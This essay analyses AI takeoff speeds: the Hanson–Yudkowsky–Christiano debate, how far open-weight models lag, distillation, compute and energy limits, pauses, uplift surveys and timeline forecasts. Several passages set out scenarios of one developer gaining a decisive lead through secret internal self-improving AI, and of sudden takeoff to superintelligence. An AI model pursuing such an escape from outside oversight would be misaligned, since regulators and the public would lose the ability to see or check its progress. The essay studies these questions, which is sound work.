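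*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the way gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways. Hanson still expected growth to become fast, and guessed that the economy would eventually take between a week and a month to double. Doubling every month would multiply its size roughly 4,000-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the whole economy would take part in this growth.

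Yudkowsky argued that there would be a single winner because AI systems would find it hard to trade improvements. The AI programs of 2008 had very different designs, so a change that helped one could be meaningless in another. Even two copies of the same program, if they learned about apples separately, might store the concept in incompatible ways. A self-improving AI would therefore keep its improvements, and the "compound interest" on them, to itself. Yudkowsky thought that programs able to translate each other's improvements would already understand AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have begun by then. He thought Engelbart's tools failed to take off because their output fed back into the next improvement too slowly.

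Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with a wide variety of designs and then converge on a few. He was mostly right about this, since nearly all leading language models are now Transformers, and their developers use many of the same papers, programs and datasets.

Yudkowsky's prediction was more accurate on a related question. He doubted that AI would consist of many specialized systems that could match a person only in combination, because a system able to replace a biology researcher could also learn many other jobs. Today's models are general in roughly this way. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Language models were developed by a method much closer to that than he expected. But they are trained mostly on human writing, which fits his view that AI would have to inherit a great deal of human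 knowledge.

Yudkowsky also described a path on which programmers smoothly improve an AI to average human ability even though it can't really redesign itself. He thought this unlikely and wrote that it would count against him to some degree if it happened. The path is a fair description of recent progress, but he expected the intelligence explosion to come at some point above average human ability, so a smooth rise to that level doesn't refute his main claim.

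### Weaker systems first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a position between the two in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. Developers compete to make AI useful, so they are unlikely to overlook a cheap and very valuable improvement for long. The strongest system would then arrive in a world that weaker systems had already sped up, which would reduce its owner's advantage.

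Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first but denied that they would have nearly the same effect. The first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but that didn't give anyone almost as much power. Regulation could also limit the effect of weaker AI. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes most of the time. Yudkowsky therefore expected growth to stay near its trend until an AI was powerful enough to bypass such obstacles.

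Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Chimpanzee brains share most of their design with ours, but chimpanzees have never built anything like a spaceship. Christiano explained this by saying that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for being useful, while developers do select AI for it, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that a fairly small change in design can bring many new abilities at once. This seems a good reason to take the possibility of a sudden jump seriously, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find one.

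| | Who gets ahead | What happens to world output |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | No single system, since many firms share the gains | Growth becomes much faster across the whole economy |
| Yudkowsky | One system, by a huge margin | It stays near its trend until a sudden takeoff |
| Christiano | Probably nobody by much, since slightly weaker systems already exist | It doubles in four years before it doubles in one |

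So far Christiano has been right that weaker systems would be valuable. AI that can't yet run a research programme alone already earns billions of dollars and writes most of the code at some of the companies that build it. His growth prediction hasn't been tested, and it could fail even if he is right about competition. If several companies went through a software loop at the same time, and it compressed many years of progress into one, the economy might not have four years to double at the slower pace.

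*Foom & Doom 1* defends a sharp, local takeoff on other grounds. It argues that a future kind of AI, different from language models, might need only about 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. One team could then get far ahead before rivals noticed, even without recursive self-improvement. Evidence from language models has little bearing on this possibility, which also leaves little evidence for it.

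### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide the best public measure of how quickly followers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date of each open-weight model's score on a combined index with the date a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

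These figures depend on the date, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. An average is more informative. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets about 4.4 months from METR's time horizons.

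The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which are harder to prepare for. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the gap in cybersecurity was longer than Epoch's overall average. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If a company's researchers use a model for three months before its release, a rival four months behind the company's released models is seven months behind what those researchers have.

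The leading closed developers' models score close to each other. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a score of 53. Kimi scored 55, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. This looks much more like what Hanson and Christiano expected than like one system getting far ahead of everyone else.

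Even if followers stay the same number of months behind, the gap in ability can grow. At the recent pace, a four-month lag equals 8 index points. If the leader improved ten times as fast and followers still needed four months to catch up, the gap would be about 80 points. Based on the past relationship between training compute and the index, that gap corresponds to a more than 100,000-fold difference in training compute. Followers can stay close in a software explosion only if they also copy the leader's advances faster. Their own AI could help them do this, but it would be weaker than the leader's.

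Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are gaining, because their time horizon doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. These trends are a weak basis for a forecast, though, because some of the ways followers catch up can't take them past the leader.

### Copying, distillation and secrecy

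A developer that is behind can use a leader's model to improve its own through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, filters the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can give the follower's model new skills without repeating all the experiments and training that first produced them. But the follower doesn't learn how the leader trained its model, so it may know little about how to build the next one.

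In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The lag figures don't show which view is right, since a company could be three months behind because it copies well or because it does good research of its own.

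Copying can speed up the whole field by saving companies from repeating each other's work. If five equal companies that had been working in secret began sharing every result immediately, each could draw on five times as much research. With the previous section's parallelization penalty of 3/4, their algorithms would improve about 3.3 times as fast. Real leaks are late and incomplete, so the gain is smaller. The leader benefits least because it has the least to learn from the others.

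Leaks also make discoveries less profitable. If a new method earns its inventor $100 million a month until rivals copy it, a four-month lead is worth $400 million and a one-year lead $1.2 billion. Some expensive research would be profitable only with the longer lead. Price competition can also reduce profits. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which helps users but may leave the leading developers with less money for chips. Leaks probably speed up followers more than they slow down leaders, though nobody has measured this.

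Leading developers can stop some leaks of information, as Anthropic did with its redactions in the METR study. A company could also keep its best model for internal research, so that rivals can't train on its outputs. If that model sped up research enough, the company could get far ahead before anyone outside knew. This seems a more plausible route to Yudkowsky's outcome than the one he described in 2008, because it doesn't require an AI whose design is incompatible with everyone else's.

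Companies wouldn't be equal even if they copied each other's methods perfectly. In a software loop, a company with ten times the chips could use the same algorithms to run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments. As methods spread, the number of chips each company has would matter more.

### The loops through chips and money

AI can also increase the supply of compute, but many other firms have to cooperate. In the chip-design loop, AI helps engineers design a better chip, a manufacturer produces it, and developers install it and use it to train a better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI helps firms build more factories or get more out of existing ones. Revenue from AI can pay for both loops.

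The physical work in each round limits how much AI can speed up these loops. Suppose it takes 18 months to design a chip and another 12 to manufacture and install it. If AI halves the design time, a round takes 21 months instead of 30, so the loop runs only about 1.4 times as fast. New factories take years to build, so these loops remain much slower than the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues mostly leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly for this reason.

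The supply of AI hardware is currently growing about as fast as software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while common estimates have algorithmic efficiency roughly tripling each year. But much of the growth in chips comes from companies spending more on them, so the similar pace today doesn't mean that AI could speed up both equally.

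Chip sales also tend to spread the gains among rivals. A chip designer that sells to every developer has little reason to give one of them a permanent lead, and it can charge more when all of them want its products. Hanson makes this point about firms that need inputs from each other. A company that designs chips for its own use could keep more of the advantage, but it would usually still depend on an outside manufacturer.

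The supply of chips already limits some developers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot released the model's weights, which let other companies run it on their own hardware. If some customers switch to those companies, Moonshot could use the freed chips for research, but it would not gain any new ones.

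Electricity may be a tighter limit over the next few years. In November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The agency named slow grid connections and shortages of memory and chip packaging among the obstacles.

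If AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be almost 400 times as large after five years. If AI used 100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, it would use a little under 500 in 2030 under the agency's projection. To stay within that projection, computing would have to become about 80 times more energy-efficient over the five years, or 2.4 times each year. Compute growth will therefore probably slow before 2030 unless power supply grows much faster than projected.

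Capital is a limit too, because developers have to commit money to chips and data centres long before these bring in revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments. Revenue would take 13 years to add up to that amount at the third-quarter level, or about two years if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it had just done. The financial feedback loop can therefore run quickly while investors expect such growth, but it could stop quickly if they changed their minds.

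Rivalry weakens this loop when supply can't keep up. If all developers together spend 50% more on chips and manufacturers can deliver only 20% more, the average price rises by 25%. A single company can still get ahead by outbidding the others, but the industry's total compute grows much less than its spending. High prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, though the new chips arrive years later.

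### Slowing down alone or together

Competition discourages a company from slowing down, even if its staff think the loop is becoming dangerous. At the recent pace of about 2 index points a month, a company that stopped for three months would lose 6 points relative to its rivals. If the pace doubled, it would lose 12. Faster progress may therefore strengthen the case for a pause while also increasing how much ground a company would lose by pausing.

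In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down. The usual counter-argument is that rivals would carry on, so whoever slowed down would lose influence over AI without making the world much safer. In the American debate, these rivals are often Chinese companies.

This is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, especially when the leaders are as close as they were in October. It is weaker against a short pause by a company with a clear lead. It is also incomplete, because some followers depend on the leader. A company three months behind would catch up about three months after the leader stopped. If it had learned everything from the leader, it would then have nothing left to copy, but if it had copied nothing, it would go on to pass the leader. Real followers are somewhere in between, so the uncertainty about distillation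 matters here too.

A developer that pauses alone can lose ground to its rivals. An agreement that slows everyone at once would avoid this, so each participant would give up much less. But developers that are behind may suspect that the leaders want to preserve their position. Anthropic, for example, had the highest-scoring public model in Raschka's comparison. An agreement would appeal more to the developers that are behind if it let them share in the benefits.

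In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed ways to make rivalry between AI developers less dangerous. Hanson suggested that developers who feared losing could exchange shares or certain kinds of information, since a firm with a large stake in its rival has less to lose if the rival wins. He also wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for harm their AI caused, which would give insurers a reason to test it and slow development when necessary. Yudkowsky also suggested binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky work. Competition law might restrict some of these arrangements, and insurance can't do much about a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

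Governments could instead impose the same limits on every company. Limits on chips and large data centres are easier to enforce than limits on ideas, because the equipment is bulky and comes from few suppliers. These limits would slow the feedback loops that run through hardware, but developers could keep improving software on the chips they already had. To slow the software loop too, inspectors would need to know how much research AI was doing inside each company, which is the kind of information companies most want to keep secret. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

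An agreement that left some developers out could still be useful. Suppose its members are six months ahead of everyone else and slow to half speed. Outsiders who keep their old pace without copying anything would need a year to catch up, and outsiders who depend partly on copying the members would need longer.

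## Surveys of researchers and forecasts

The simplest way to find out how much AI speeds up research inside a company is to ask its researchers. Surveys are inexpensive, and they can cover unreleased models and kinds of work that no benchmark tests. But people find it hard to say how much they would have done without AI, and the errors in their answers carry over into forecasts based on them.

### What researchers report

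METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value would have remained without AI. The median answers implied that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. When METR asked about speed instead, the median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast.

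The sample is far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR paid about 70% of participants. The answers were also somewhat inconsistent. Someone who would have needed two months to do one month's work without AI should also say that half the value of that month's work would have remained without it, but the medians for these two questions didn't match.

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees about Claude Mythos Preview, which the company reported in the model's system card in April. The Decoder calls the figure a median, while the AI Futures Project calls it a geometric mean. The choice of average can matter a lot. In an earlier Anthropic survey that wunan discusses on the forum LessWrong, heavy AI users reported a median uplift of 2 but a mean above 3. By the time of METR's November study, staff were reporting an average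 of about 12, though only in informal polls, where the wording and respondents can easily change from one poll to the next.

### Why these figures mislead

People misjudge their own speed. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who had become slower with AI believed they had become faster. The median respondent to the 2026 survey put the value of AI in March 2025 at 1.3 times, though the trial measured a slowdown in that period. The two groups did different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the gap is a reason for caution about the survey estimates. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

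Even an accurate report of how much AI speeds up work can overstate how much value it adds. Suppose AI doesn't help with 20 hours of a researcher's 40-hour week. In the other 20 hours, the researcher uses AI to do work that would have taken 100 hours without it. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, a threefold increase in speed. But if 60 of those 100 hours of work are for things like interactive dashboards, worth a third as much per hour as ordinary work, the week's output is worth only 80 ordinary hours, so its value has doubled. These numbers are invented, but METR thinks lower-value work like this is probably why its speed figure is higher than its value figures.

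"Productivity" also has several meanings. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, distinguishes between them in its challenge to the fourfold claim:

| Meaning of a fourfold uplift | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Serial labour | Everyone works four times as fast at everything, but without AI |
| Parallel labour | The company has four times as many similar people, but without AI |
| Current work | Last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI |

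The serial meaning is the strongest, since it avoids the parallelization penalty. The third is the weakest, because it counts work that people took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic hadn't made clear which meaning it intended, but it wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model.

Redwood's author guessed that the serial uplift was really about 1.55, and that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. To see what 4 would mean, Redwood assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$, where $L$ is the speed of labour and $K$ is compute for experiments, and that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress. With a serial uplift of 4, the overall pace would be

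$$\frac{2}{3}\times 4^{0.55}+\frac{1}{3}\approx 1.75$$

times as fast. The same formula gives only about 1.2 for an uplift of 1.55. The exponent on labour is uncertain, and Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold uplift would make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

If the fourfold uplift had been real, the Redwood author's median forecast for an AI that automates coding would have moved from four years away to about 1.3. So a large change in the forecast depended on a survey question whose wording Anthropic hadn't published. Redwood's lower guess looks more plausible for spring 2026, since a fourfold uplift would have put Anthropic close to a doubling of its pace six months before METR found one. The guess is little help in judging the figure of 12, because models had improved a great deal by then.

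METR also criticized the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, a miscounted answer, its framing and its coarse answer choices. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, so one person's answer counted for more than 5% of the total. A coarse question can also miss the most important change. If the only question is whether AI can replace a researcher, everyone can truthfully answer no while AI doubles the pace of research.

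METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of individual researchers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR suggests that a future survey could test such answers by actually taking AI away from some respondents, which would give people a reason to answer carefully. Even then, employees might undervalue AI, because most of the benefit goes to their employer.

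### Forecasts based on judgement

In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects, how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

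When the forecasters assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that good at research, but both groups thought a threefold acceleration unlikely even if it did. The medians could shift easily because there were so few participants, and some of their answers to certain questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

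Nobody can score this forecast yet, because the last two-year period that counts starts in January 2027. If progress in 2027 were only twice as fast as in 2018–2024, the forecast could still come true, but progress in 2028 would have to be four times as fast as in 2018–2024. METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic makes the forecast more likely to come true than it seemed in 2025, especially because METR measured the speed-up against a later period, when progress may already have been faster than in 2018–2024.

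In *Automating AI Research*, published on May 4, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a probability of about 60% that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027. Such a system could exist without accelerating progress, so Clark's 60% doesn't conflict with the pilot's 20%.

Clark's argument rests on public benchmarks. For example, the best score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published results from a paper's code, rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where models improve small language models, the best AI systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for versions made by professional developers. Clark thinks AI can already automate much or perhaps all of the engineering, and that engineering drives most progress. Clark didn't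 give 2027 a higher probability because AI still lacks creativity, in his view. If automation hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency.

The 60% figure is a subjective estimate, not the result of a formula. Someone could accept every benchmark score and still say 20% because they think research judgement is a separate and much harder problem.

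### Forecasts based on models

Model-based forecasts, such as Forethought's odds for a software explosion, make it easier to see which assumption drives the result, but people still choose the assumptions. The best-documented series of these forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

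In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the new model had AI speeding up research less before that point. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved a median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, after coding agents had improved faster than expected. A Redwood Research forecaster describes a similar change in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The forecaster saw one surprisingly good model as weak evidence, since some variation is normal, but found a second one soon afterwards harder to dismiss.

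By August, the group had added a method that depends directly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's median estimates, the uplift was 2 in August 2026, the gain doubles every five months, and coding is automated at an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

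$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and leads to May 2028. If the uplift had really been 4 in August, as Anthropic's staff had reported in March, the date would be about September 2027. With Redwood's 1.55, it would be about October 2028. A disagreement about one survey figure thus moves the forecast by a year.

The final August forecasts combined several such methods, using weights each author chose. The median dates for automated coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three used the same model, so the gap of more than two years between the earliest and latest dates came from their judgement.

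METR's study of Anthropic then changed the forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define the term roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

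The forecasters use METR's study to estimate that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They use several methods to forecast a date from this estimate and other data.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
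| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the methods use the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1.7 is also uncertain. It would be only about 1.24 if the overall speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range.

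The last row is also questionable because it uses only the few model runs in which progress was at least 1.7 times as fast by November. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model gave this less than a 4% chance. Selecting those runs assumes that the model was right and reality followed one of its less likely paths. The model may instead have been wrong, in which case those runs are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion.

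Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are updating their views too quickly. METR measured how much AI helps with AI research, so its study isn't evidence that a superhuman AI researcher could soon master every other field. Mastering other fields may require data from outside AI research, as the sceptics about data argue. Tadepalli also suspects that more compute for experiments caused some of Anthropic's acceleration. The point about other fields seems right, and it makes the forecast for white-collar work much less secure than the one for AI research.

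### How earlier forecasts have done

Most forecasts of general AI progress that can already be checked underestimated how fast it would be. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several of them with what had happened by October 2026.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
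| Most of a forecasting panel: METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters did worst and AI experts somewhat better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also turn out too high. None of these results directly tests a forecast about self-improvement, since someone could have been far too pessimistic about AI in mathematics and still be right that AI won't accelerate its own development.

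*AI 2027* is more relevant because it predicted how much AI would speed up research. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August the group put it at 70–90%. But the February average depended heavily on benchmarks and data-centre construction. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the research speed-up from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted.

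After METR's study, the same authors calculated that AI's contribution to the pace was five months ahead of the scenario. If that is right, the original scenario was more accurate on this point than the more elaborate model that replaced it, which predicted less acceleration before full automation. The size of the reversal in nine months also shows how little anyone knew about uplift when the authors scored the first forecast.

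Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can also be tested soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it a probability of about 6%, using a more precise definition of its own. OpenAI's goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 has already come due, but judging whether OpenAI met it requires first deciding what an intern must be able to do.
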